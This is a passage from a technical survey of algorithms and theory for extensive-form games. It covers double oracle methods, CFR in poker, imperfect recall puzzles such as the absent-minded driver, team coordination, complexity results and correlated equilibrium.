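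They also construct games in which the list has to grow exponentially long. In one, both players pick a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 by writing its k binary digits, without seeing the other's. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number. If the largest number on the lists is M, no best response exceeds M + 1, because picking a higher number earns only 1 against M instead of 2. Starting from random numbers, the largest number therefore rises by at most one per round, and the algorithm needs on the order of 2ᵏ rounds.

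A machine with about k states can referee this game, but the game's full tree is exponentially large, so the example does not show that double oracle is slow relative to the size of a tree. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a zero-sum tree in which each player could reach an equilibrium by mixing only two plans. Their proof assumes the worst possible starting plans and the worst possible choice between equally good alternatives, so it does not rule out that a sensible tie-breaking rule avoids the problem on trees.

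Mixing can also require long lists of plans, even in very simple games. In an example from *XDO* (2021), player 1 chooses which of two rock-paper-scissors games to play, and both players then play it. Player 2 has 3 × 3 = 9 plans, and would have 3ⁿ if there were n such games to choose from. In 122 of 150 trials from random starting plans, PSRO added all nine plans to its list.

The paper's remedy, extensive-form double oracle, lists actions instead of plans. It solves a smaller tree in which a player may take an action at an information set if any best response so far has chosen it there. Three plans can supply all of player 2's actions in both games, and the smaller tree contains every combination of those actions. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of information sets. An earlier algorithm, sequence-form double oracle (2014), also has a polynomial bound on its rounds.

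An algorithm that finishes in few rounds can still need a lot of computation, because it has to solve a restricted tree in each round. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that extensive-form double oracle keeps halving the error it allows in those solutions. In the worst case, the number of halvings equals the number of information sets, which makes the computation exponential again. The paper's alternative, periodic double oracle, adds best responses at regular intervals. In a sequential version of the Colonel Blotto game, it came much closer to equilibrium after a million visits to information sets.

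### Results in poker

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on heads-up limit hold'em, which they simplified by sorting similar hands into buckets. The table below gives exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent would win per hand, in thousandths of a small bet. A player who always folds loses 750 per hand.

| Buckets per betting round | Positions | Rounds of CFR | Hours | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
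| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326, on four processors | 2.2 |

The largest of these games was about a hundred times the size of any solved before. To save time, the program drew one sequence of buckets at random in each round and updated only the 18,496 positions that could then occur. The number of rounds needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, although the general bound grows with the square of that number. The exploitability figures apply only to the simplified games, since an opponent who sees the actual cards may find other weaknesses. In full hold'em, however, the ten-bucket strategy beat the five-bucket one by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

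CFR has performed well in games with more than two players, although it isn't guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in them. Gibson's CFR program won the three-player limit hold'em events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a game with more than 10¹⁷ decision states.

The near-exact solution of heads-up limit hold'em, announced in 2015, took 68 days on 4,800 processors. It used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero after every update. In the Kuhn poker example, the regret total for folding the Queen was −5/12 after two rounds. Under the original method, player 1 would not fold the Queen again until this total rose above zero, even if player 2 stopped bluffing at once, whereas CFR+ would reset the total to zero.

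In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets, which makes the tree far larger. In 2017 the program Libratus played about 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals. According to the blog int8, it beat all four, by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes how such programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance with a sampling version of CFR, then refine it during play for the current situation. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus, published a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

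Brown, Lerer and colleagues wrote in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) that every top poker program of the previous seven years had used CFR with a table of totals. Their version replaces the table with neural networks, which estimate regrets at information sets the program has never visited.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

According to *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026), CFR with regret totals cut off at zero is still the standard method for large games. Much of its speed comes from having the players take turns updating, so that player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just computed. Taking turns is routinely ten to a hundred times faster than updating simultaneously, and nobody has fully explained why.

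Li and Huang tested the common guess that alternation, where players take turns updating, works like an optimistic algorithm with a perfect forecast. On small tables, they gave two methods the same fresh information about player 1. One added it to player 2's stored regrets, as alternation does, while the other used it for a single forecast and then discarded it. The forecasting method ended 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium, with a median of about 29. In wider tests that included Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, the standard optimistic methods beat alternation in some kinds of game and lost to it in others.

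Theory now explains some of the practical results. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that a form of CFR can keep total regret below a constant, however many rounds the players play, and that the best of the first T rounds is within order 1/√T of equilibrium. Both results require a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that reaches every information set. In Kuhn poker, these are the equilibria in which player 1 bluffs with the Jack with probability strictly between 0 and 1/3.

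Other work speeds up each round. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) spreads the computation over many processors. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from translating the game into a fixed sequence of operations that a graphics processor can replay in every round.

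## Players who forget, and teams that cannot communicate

Kuhn's theorem makes lotteries over plans and behavioural strategies interchangeable, but only for a player with perfect recall. A player who forgets may do better with one than the other, and which is better depends on what he forgets. Two small games show one case each.

### The forgetful penalty taker

A penalty taker picks a side, forgets which side he picked, and then picks again. The keeper guesses a side without seeing either pick. The taker scores only if his two picks match and the keeper guesses the other side. A goal gives the taker 1 and the keeper −1. If he doesn't score, both get 0.

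The taker has one information set for each pick. The set for the second pick contains two positions, one after "left" and one after "right". His records at these two positions differ, so he has imperfect recall. He is not absentminded, because he knows which pick he is making.

If the kicker tosses a coin before the game to choose between the plans "left, left" and "right, right", his two picks always match, and he scores half the time whatever the keeper does. He cannot guarantee more, because a keeper who guesses at random stops half the kicks where the picks match.

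With a behavioural strategy, he picks left with probability p the first time and, independently, with probability q the second time. He scores with probability pq if the keeper chooses right, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if she chooses left. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. He can guarantee a 1/4 chance of scoring by choosing p = q = 1/2, but half of his kicks then fail because his two picks do not match.

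This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Suppose it had one, in which the keeper guesses left with probability g. The taker could always pick right and score with probability g, or always pick left and score with probability 1 − g. One of these is at least 1/2, so he must score with probability at least 1/2 in the equilibrium. But the keeper also plays a best response, and she can hold his scoring probability to at most 1/4 against any behavioural strategy he uses, which contradicts the first bound.

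Nash's theorem still applies to normal-form strategies, and the taker's coin toss and the keeper's random guess form an equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to behavioural strategies because it requires the average of two best responses to be a best response too. Against a random keeper, "left, left" and "right, right" each score half the time, but the behavioural strategy halfway between them scores only a quarter of the time.

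The penalty game is a variation on a two-player zero-sum game from *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008). Wichardt used the original game to show that a finite game without perfect recall may have no behavioural equilibrium.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives the opposite case. A driver sits in a bar and plans his way home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

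Both junctions belong to one information set, so the driver is absentminded. He has only two pure plans, and neither gets him home. With "exit" he leaves at the first junction and earns 0, and with "continue" he reaches the motel and earns 1. If he chooses between these plans by lottery, he earns between 0 and 1 on average.

If he instead makes a fresh random choice at each junction and continues with probability x, he gets home with probability x(1 − x) and reaches the motel with probability x². His expected payoff is

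4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²,

which is largest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He then gets home in two cases out of nine, and no lottery over plans can do this.

Only absentmindedness can give behavioural strategies this advantage. Without it, the product rule converts every behavioural strategy into an equivalent lottery over pure plans. A lone decision maker who is not absentminded doesn't need to randomise, because a lottery's payoff is an average over plans and at least one plan must do as well as the average.

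### Planning in the bar, deciding at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to change his plan on the road, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose first that he can only use pure plans. In the bar he chooses "continue", which earns 1. When he comes to a junction, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to earn an average of 2.

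Randomising does not remove the problem. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on arriving at a junction he can give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he now considers continuing with some other probability x from here on, he expects

3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x).

This is 1.6 at x = 2/3 but 1.8 at x = 1/3, so he would like to switch to 1/3. The only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, less than the 4/3 he could have had. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that with imperfect recall, a plan that is optimal in advance may no longer look optimal when it is time to carry it out.

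Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the calculation gives the driver too much control. At a junction he can decide only what to do there. If this is the first junction, he will decide again at the second, and he has to take that later choice as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Continuing here then earns 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 if this is the first junction, and 1 if it is the second. Exiting earns 0 or 4. The two actions are worth

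- continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5
- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In their view there is no paradox.

The switch to 1/3 also contradicts the belief it is based on. If the driver reasoned this way at every junction, the driver would have used 1/3 at the first one too, and the probability of being at the first would be 3/4 instead of 3/5. One can still defend Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation for a driver who believes that a change of mind now will carry over to the next junction. The dispute is therefore about what a decision at one visit to an information set determines about the other visits.

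Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves described the approach that counts each visit as a separate decision, which they called "modified multiselves". *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends it to games with several players and shows that the resulting equilibria always exist. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) studies a related concept that also requires good play at information sets the equilibrium does not reach.

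*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of equilibrium that recent papers name after theories of rational choice. In an EDT equilibrium (for evidential decision theory), no player gains by changing the probabilities at every visit to one information set. In a CDT equilibrium (for causal decision theory), no player gains by changing them at a single visit. Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. In the driver's problem, all three give 2/3.

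CDT and EDT equilibria can differ in other problems. Suppose an absentminded player reaches the same junction twice and chooses left or right each time. He gets 2 for going left both times, 1 for going right both times and 0 for a mixture. If he expects to go right at the other visit, he should go right at this one too, so "always right" is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because switching to left across the whole information set changes both choices and doubles his payoff. A poor plan can therefore pass a test applied at the junction. When several plans pass, Aumann, Hart and Perry leave the choice among them to the planning stage.

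### Can a forgetful player follow a lottery over plans?

There are two views on which kind of strategy suits a player with imperfect recall. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, prefer behavioural strategies. They argue that a lottery over plans requires memory the player lacks, because it coordinates his choices at different information sets. To carry out his coin toss, the penalty taker has to know at his second pick how the coin landed, which would also tell him which side he picked first.

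The other view is that the result of the lottery can be stored outside the player's memory of the game. He could write his plan on a slip of paper before the match, or a computer program could keep a random number from the start. The slip reveals his first pick, but so does a pure plan, since a player who knows he is following "left, left" can work out his first pick even if he does not remember making it. Anyone who objects to lotteries for this reason should have some doubts about pure plans too.

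The choice between behavioural strategies and lotteries over plans should depend on what the model represents. Behavioural strategies fit a person who knows only what the information set contains at each decision. They also suit absentminded players, for whom a lottery over plans may be unable to produce the best behaviour, as is the case for the driver. Lotteries fit a player who can run the lottery in advance and consult the result later, and the clearest example is a group of people.

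### A team as one forgetful player

Members of a team may want the same outcome but have different information and be unable to talk during the game, like two defenders at bridge or poker players who secretly collude. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a team as a single player, a coordinator who moves at every information set of every member. Even if each member has a perfect memory, the coordinator has imperfect recall, because when the move passes from one member to the next, it loses whatever only the first member knew.

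Conversely, any forgetful player who is not absentminded becomes a team if a different person takes over each of his information sets. The penalty taker, for example, becomes two strikers who each pick a side without seeing the other's pick.

When the coordinator uses a behavioural strategy, the members randomise independently. When the coordinator uses a normal-form strategy, the members draw a joint plan before the game and each carries out their own part. The joint draw requires no communication during play and no unusual memory, so the objection to lotteries is no longer persuasive.

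Carminati and colleagues give an example in which the agreement matters. Chance picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the number only to Alice. Alice then says "0" or "1" aloud to everyone. Her teammate Bob and their opponent each guess the number. The team gets 1 if Bob is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise, so Alice has to tell Bob the number without telling the opponent.

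If Alice and Bob toss a coin beforehand, they can agree that Alice announces the true number after heads and the false one after tails. Bob knows how the coin landed, so he is always right. The opponent, who doesn't know, learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time. The team's expected payoff is 0.

Without the shared coin, Bob and the opponent have the same information when they interpret the announcement. Let r be the probability that the number is 1 after a given announcement, and q the probability that Bob guesses 1. The team wins with probability rq if the opponent guesses 0, and (1 − r)(1 − q) if she guesses 1. These are the same two expressions as for the penalty taker, and the smaller is again at most 1/4. The opponent can choose the guess that gives the smaller probability, so the team's expected payoff is at most −1/2.

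We would miss this loss if we treated the members as separate players. Suppose the two strikers and the keeper each pick a side at random. Neither striker can gain by changing only his own pick, so the three strategies are a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. If both strikers switched to left, they would score half the time instead of a quarter. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller showed in 1997 that a team's best independent strategies against a single opponent always form an equilibrium in this weaker sense.

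### What memory is worth

To measure how much a player loses by forgetting, Berker and colleagues divide his payoff with perfect recall by his payoff without it. If the driver could remember passing the first exit, he would take the second and earn 4, three times the 4/3 he can earn without remembering. In other problems the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

With several players, better memory can also make everyone worse off. In an example from the same paper, Alice considers giving her savings to an investment bot, which must first pass a free trial. The bot can cooperate or cheat. If it cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best to cooperate both times, because any attempt to cheat is too likely to happen during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it,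 and both gain. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and cheat afterwards, so Alice, who foresees this, does not give it her savings.

A lone decision maker can always ignore extra memory, so it cannot lower the best payoff available to him. Berker and colleagues show that extra memory can still lower his payoff in some EDT and CDT equilibria. They regard this as a flaw in these concepts and propose refinements that remove it.

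### Forgetting only one's own actions

Lotteries over plans can fully make up for a kind of forgetting that Mamoru Kaneko and J. Jude Kline described in 1995. A player has A-loss recall if, for any two positions in the same information set, his records are either identical or first differ in the action he took at one particular information set. He may forget what he did there, but he remembers everything he observed.

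The penalty taker has A-loss recall because his two records differ only in his first pick. The player in Kuhn poker who forgets his card after checking does not, because he has forgotten an observation rather than one of his own actions. At the information set where he faces a bet, one record begins with the Jack and another with the King.

According to *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, lotteries over plans make up for missing memory exactly when the player has A-loss recall. The penalty taker has it. A plan that starts with "left" can never reach the position after "right", and vice versa, so splitting his second information set in two changes nothing for someone who follows a plan. After the split he has perfect recall, and he can guarantee the same 1/2 as before. The forgetful poker player's information set does not split in this way, because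 a plan that checks with both the Jack and the King can lead to either position, and he has to choose one action for both.

Carminati and colleagues point out that this splitting turns every game with A-loss recall into one with perfect recall, so finding a lottery that forms part of an equilibrium takes only polynomial time.

Behavioural strategies benefit less. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) list what researchers know about the best guarantee a player can achieve with them in a zero-sum game:

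| Player seeking the guarantee | Opponent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A-loss recall | none | polynomial |
| perfect recall | A-loss recall | polynomial |
| A-loss recall | perfect recall | NP-hard |

In the second row, only the opponent forgets. Her best reply to a known strategy can be a pure plan, so splitting her information sets does not give her a better reply. In the last row, the player himself must randomise independently at each information set, and splitting those sets would let him coordinate his choices in ways he otherwise cannot.

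Gimbert and colleagues also enlarge the class of easy one-player problems by changing the order of decisions. In their example, Alice and Bob form a team, and each chooses a side of a coin. Chance first draws 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The team wins if the sides match after an even number or differ after an odd one. Alice learns only whether the number is 2, and Bob learns nothing. Alice chooses first, so by Bob's move the team has forgotten what it knew about the number at hers, and it therefore does not have A-loss recall.

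If Bob chooses first instead, Alice still cannot see his choice, but the team has now forgotten only one of its own actions, which A-loss recall allows. Every outcome keeps the same probability, because the probabilities along a path have the same product in any order. The new problem is therefore equivalent to the old one, and it is easy to solve. The team's best chance of winning is 2/3, which it can achieve by always choosing heads, for instance.

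The paper gives an algorithm that finds such a reordering, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the tree. For example, no reordering works if Bob sees Alice's coin but not the number. Gimbert and colleagues prove that, whenever nobody is absentminded, one can still build an equivalent problem with A-loss recall by adding decisions. But they also construct trees with on the order of n² endings whose smallest equivalent with A-loss recall has on the order of 2ⁿ endings.

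### Why forgetting makes games hard

In a 1992 paper, Koller and Megiddo showed how to solve zero-sum game trees in polynomial time when players have perfect recall, and proved that the task is NP-hard without perfect recall. Even a team with no opponent can face a hard problem, as Carminati and colleagues show in a short proof based on one by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern.

Some logical formulas consist of clauses with three variables each, such as "x or y or not z". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of such a formula is a standard NP-hard problem. In the game, chance picks a clause at random and then one of its three variables. Alice sees only the variable and assigns it a truth value. Bob sees only the clause and names one of its variables. They win if Bob names the variable Alice saw and her value for it makes the clause true.

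Alice's pure plans are the possible assignments. Bob names the right variable with probability 1/3 whatever he does, so he should name one whose value in Alice's assignment satisfies the clause, if there is one. The team's probability of winning is then one third of the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies, so it can reach 1/3 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. The tree has 18 endings per clause, so a fast method for solving such games would also solve the logical problem quickly. Even getting within some fixed distance of the best probability is NP-hard.

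The value Alice gives a variable has to suit every clause that contains it, because she does not know which of those clauses Bob has seen. No player in this game has to deceive anyone or randomise.

Absentminded players can face an additional difficulty. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, describe a player who chooses left or right three times in a row, always at the same information set. He gets −2 if he goes left every time, −1 if he goes right every time and 0 otherwise. If he goes left with probability p, he expects

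−2p³ − (1 − p)³,

which is largest at p = √2 − 1. The payoffs are whole numbers, but the best probability is irrational, as it can be in three-player equilibria. Koller and Megiddo had earlier found a two-player game with this property. Complexity results for behavioural strategies therefore ask whether a player can reach a given payoff, or come close to it.

In one-player games without chance, allowing randomisation can make an easy problem hard. A player can find the best pure plan by checking, for each ending, whether the path to it ever requires two different actions at the same information set. But Hansen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a behavioural strategy can reach a given expected payoff is NP-hard. By contrast, in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall and chance moves, finding the best pure plan is NP-hard but finding the best behavioural strategy is not.

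They also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a zero-sum game has a behavioural equilibrium. In their game, player 1 names a clause of a formula twice at the same information set and incurs a large penalty if the two answers differ. Player 2 then assigns truth values to the clause's three variables, one at a time, without knowing which clause it is. Player 1 gets 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, player 2 can use it, and the game has an equilibrium. If no assignment does, the penalty makes player 1 name one clause almost every time. Player 2 would respond with values that satisfy this clause, but player 1 would then prefer a different clause, so there is no equilibrium.

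Carminati and colleagues determine how the difficulty depends on the kind of strategy and on the opponent, for games without absentmindedness:

| | Team against one player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over joint plans | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Independent randomising | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP questions. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", where even checking a proposed choice may be NP-hard. Most researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than Δ₂ᵖ.

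The lower row is harder because independent strategies cannot be averaged. With lotteries, the highest payoff one team can guarantee equals the lowest the other can hold it to, so the problem has the structure of a linear program. The ellipsoid method can solve it by repeatedly finding a team's best response, which is an NP problem. With independent strategies the two payoffs may differ, as they do for the penalty taker, and this method no longer works. Both results for two teams hold even if the teams have a fixed number of members and the game has no chance moves.

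Estimating the benefit of a better memory can be equally hard. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) consider a lone decision maker who is not absentminded. They study the largest possible ratio between his payoffs with and without perfect recall when the payoffs at the endings can be any non-negative numbers. Deciding whether this ratio can reach a given number is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

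### The belief game

These results rule out a method that is fast for every team, unless widely held conjectures are wrong. Methods can still be fast for teams whose members know almost the same things. Carminati and colleagues convert the game into one with perfect recall and keep the amount of computation low for such teams.

Their conversion can be pictured as adding a coordinator who sees only what the team as a whole will never forget. In poker, this includes the bets but not the members' cards. Because the right action depends on a card the coordinator hasn't seen, the coordinator issues a prescription, which names an action for each card the acting member might hold. The member takes the action named for the card they hold. The coordinator sees that action and rules out every card for which the prescription named a different action. The positions that remain possible form the coordinator's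 belief.

The team members exchange no messages during the game. Before it starts, the team draws a complete plan for the coordinator, and each member works out the prescriptions on their own.

The resulting belief game has perfect recall, and its pure plans correspond one to one to the reduced plans of the original. For the player in Kuhn poker who forgets his card after checking, it works like this:

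1. The coordinator chooses "bet" or "check" for each of the three cards, which makes 2³ = 8 prescriptions.
2. If the prescription is to bet with every card, player 1 has no further decision.
3. After each of the other seven, player 2 may respond to a check with a bet. The coordinator then knows only which cards player 1 would have checked, and chooses "fold" or "call" for all of them together.

These choices produce the forgetful player's 15 reduced plans. Standard methods for perfect recall, including counterfactual regret minimisation, now apply.

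The first step can make the game much larger, since c cards would give 2^c prescriptions. Carminati and colleagues bound this growth using a number k, the information complexity. Roughly, k counts the information sets whose actions the coordinator must still track at any one point because no later information set preserves them. It is 1 for a player with perfect recall and 4 for the forgetful poker player, who must account for his three opening information sets and the one at which he faces a bet. If b is the largest number of actions at any position and d is the depth of the tree, the belief game has at most b^(d(2k + 1)) nodes. Carminati and colleagues also construct games whose belief games come close to this size.

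Much of this is repetition. Different prescriptions can lead to the same belief, and the rest of the game is then the same, but a tree has to contain a separate copy for each. The team belief DAG merges the copies. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that branches may join again. For an original tree with |H| nodes, it has at most

|H| (b + 1)^(k + 1)

connections for each side. The factor (b + 1)^k arises because each of the k information sets is either unreached or has one of b actions. The depth d no longer appears in the exponent. The algorithm builds the DAG directly from the original game, so it never has to construct the larger belief game. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation then runs on the DAG, with work per round proportional to the number of connections.

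The factor b cannot disappear in general. Suppose two team members each privately receive a number from 1 to k and name a point in a network. They must name the same point if their numbers are equal, and two directly linked points otherwise. They can win every time only if the network contains k points that are all linked to one another. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can find such groups in a time that depends on k only through a separate factor. If both sides remember all their own actions, however, breaking each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions replaces b + 1 with 3 in the factor that grows with k.

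Even a moderate k can make 3^k impractically large. For four-player Texas hold'em in two teams of two, Carminati and colleagues put k at no more than 2,652, since each player has 1,326 possible pairs of cards. That bound is far smaller than the game tree, but 3^2,652 has more than 1,200 digits.

### Experiments with teams

Carminati and colleagues tested the method on small card and dice games. In the three-player version of Kuhn poker, two players form a team against the third. The next table shows how the size grows with the number of cards. Its last column gives the connections in the team's DAG:

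| Cards | Nodes in the original tree | k | Nodes in the belief game | Connections in the DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 6 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 8 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 12 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 16 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |

With twelve cards, the original tree has only 33,001 nodes, but the program ran out of memory.

The paper compares the DAG with column generation, a version of the double oracle algorithm that lists joint plans and finds best responses with an integer program. The times below are for reaching an error of 0.0001, with the time to build the DAG in its own column. In every game, two players form a team against the third:

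| Game | Nodes | k | Building the DAG | Solving with the DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 66 s | 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Leduc hold'em, 3 ranks | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 46 s |
| Leduc hold'em, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 16 s | 5 s | 28 min |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 63 s | 88 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc hold'em, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18 s | 25 s | over 6 h |

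The DAG method solves the largest tree in the table, which has the smallest k, in under a minute. Column generation is far quicker on the smallest tree, which has the largest k, and it also solved the twelve-card version of Kuhn poker in 1.4 seconds. The DAG method suits long games in which teammates share most of their information, while column generation suits short games in which each member has many possible hands but a few joint plans are enough. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two.

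The belief game requires all nodes in an information set to lie at the same depth of the tree, so players always know how many moves have passed. This excludes the absent-minded driver and some players who lose track of time without being absent-minded.

### Proving optimality with sums of squares

Zheng and colleagues use behavioural strategies and allow absentmindedness. The expected payoff is the sum of each ending's payoff times a product of action probabilities, so it is a polynomial. Without perfect recall, the sequence form cannot remove these products, so one has to optimise the polynomial directly.

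One way to prove that no strategy earns more than some number t is to write t minus the payoff as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For the absent-minded driver, one square is enough:

4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only at x = 2/3, so no x gives a payoff above 4/3, and only x = 2/3 gives exactly 4/3. In general, the proof may also use terms that are nonnegative whenever the probabilities are valid.

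The method searches for the smallest t that has such a proof. It proceeds in levels, each allowing polynomials of a higher degree than the last. The search at each level is a semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program and can also be solved with efficient algorithms. The bounds approach the best payoff as the level rises. Zheng and colleagues prove that some finite level gives the exact answer in almost all one-player games, and in all those without absentmindedness, where the level depends on the number of information sets. For several players, a related procedure finds a behavioural equilibrium or proves that there is none.

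This doesn't remove the NP-hardness, because the programs grow quickly with each level. At level d with m unknown probabilities, the main matrix has a row for every product of up to d unknowns, including products that repeat an unknown. With 20 unknowns and d = 5, the matrix has 53,130 rows.

The first level is enough for one-player games that the paper calls SOS-concave. In a concave game, no player loses by replacing a coin toss between two strategies with the strategy halfway between them, and a behavioural equilibrium always exists. The driver's problem is concave, but the penalty taker's is not, because the halfway strategy scores half as often as the coin toss. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, prove that recognising concave games is NP-hard once a player's payoff contains products of three or more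 of their own probabilities. They also use sums of squares to test for concavity. If a game fails the test at some level, a single semidefinite program finds the closest game that passes it.

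## Correlated equilibrium: recommending a whole plan

Members of a team all want the same outcome, so each is willing to carry out their part of a joint plan drawn by lottery before the game. Players with different aims may refuse unless following their assigned plan is in their own interest. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to describe lotteries that meet this condition for every player.

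### Private advice in a table

Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can yield or go:

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver their own action. If driver 1 hears "go", he knows that driver 2 heard "yield", and going earns him 7 instead of 6. If he hears "yield", driver 2 is equally likely to yield or to go, so yielding earns him 4 on average and going earns 3.5. He obeys in both cases, and so does driver 2. Each earns 5 on average, compared with 14/3 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where each driver yields with probability 2/3. The advice has to be private, because a driver who knew that both had heard "yield" would go.

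In general, let μ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to player i and b to the others. The distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ μ(a, b) [uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b)] ≤ 0, summed over b,

for every player i, every recommendation a and every alternative a′. The payoffs are known numbers and each cell has its own unknown, so these conditions are linear. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, and even the one with the highest total payoff. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy μ(a, b) = x(a) y(b), and this product makes it harder to find.

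### What a whole plan reveals

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator draws a combination of pure plans and gives each player their whole plan before the first move. No player gains by replacing the plan they receive, even if the replacement depends on that plan.

Kuhn's theorem lets a player replace a lottery over plans with a behavioural strategy because only the probabilities of the endings matter. It does not turn this joint lottery into a set of behavioural strategies, because a recommended plan also gives the player information. Its entries for branches that play never reaches cannot affect the ending, but the mediator chose them together with the other players' plans, so they may reveal what the others were told.

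von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, illustrate this with a signalling game, which Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, retell with a job applicant and a company. Chance makes the applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which and sends either an eager or a generic cover letter. The company sees only the letter and accepts or rejects. The letters cost nothing, so the payoffs, the applicant's first, depend only on the applicant's type and the decision:

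| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Weak applicant | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Suppose the mediator tosses one coin to choose a letter for the strong type and another to choose one for the weak type. It tells the company to accept only the strong type's letter. An applicant who receives a whole plan learns both letters, so a weak applicant can send the strong type's letter and the scheme fails.

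No other scheme works either. Once the applicant knows the whole plan, both types have the same information about the company's plan, and both want the letter with the better chance of acceptance. In any NFCE, the company must therefore accept both types with the same overall probability q. It earns an average of 5 when it accepts and 6 when it rejects, so its expected payoff is 6 − q. Since it can get 6 by always rejecting, q must be 0, and the applicant always gets 0.

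Reduced plans do not remove the leak. Chance decides whether the applicant is strong or weak, so both letters stay in the plan.

### Revealing the advice step by step

Von Stengel and Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) for games with perfect recall. The mediator still draws all recommendations in advance, but reveals each one only when the player reaches the corresponding information set. Farina and colleagues explain that a player who disobeys receives no further advice.

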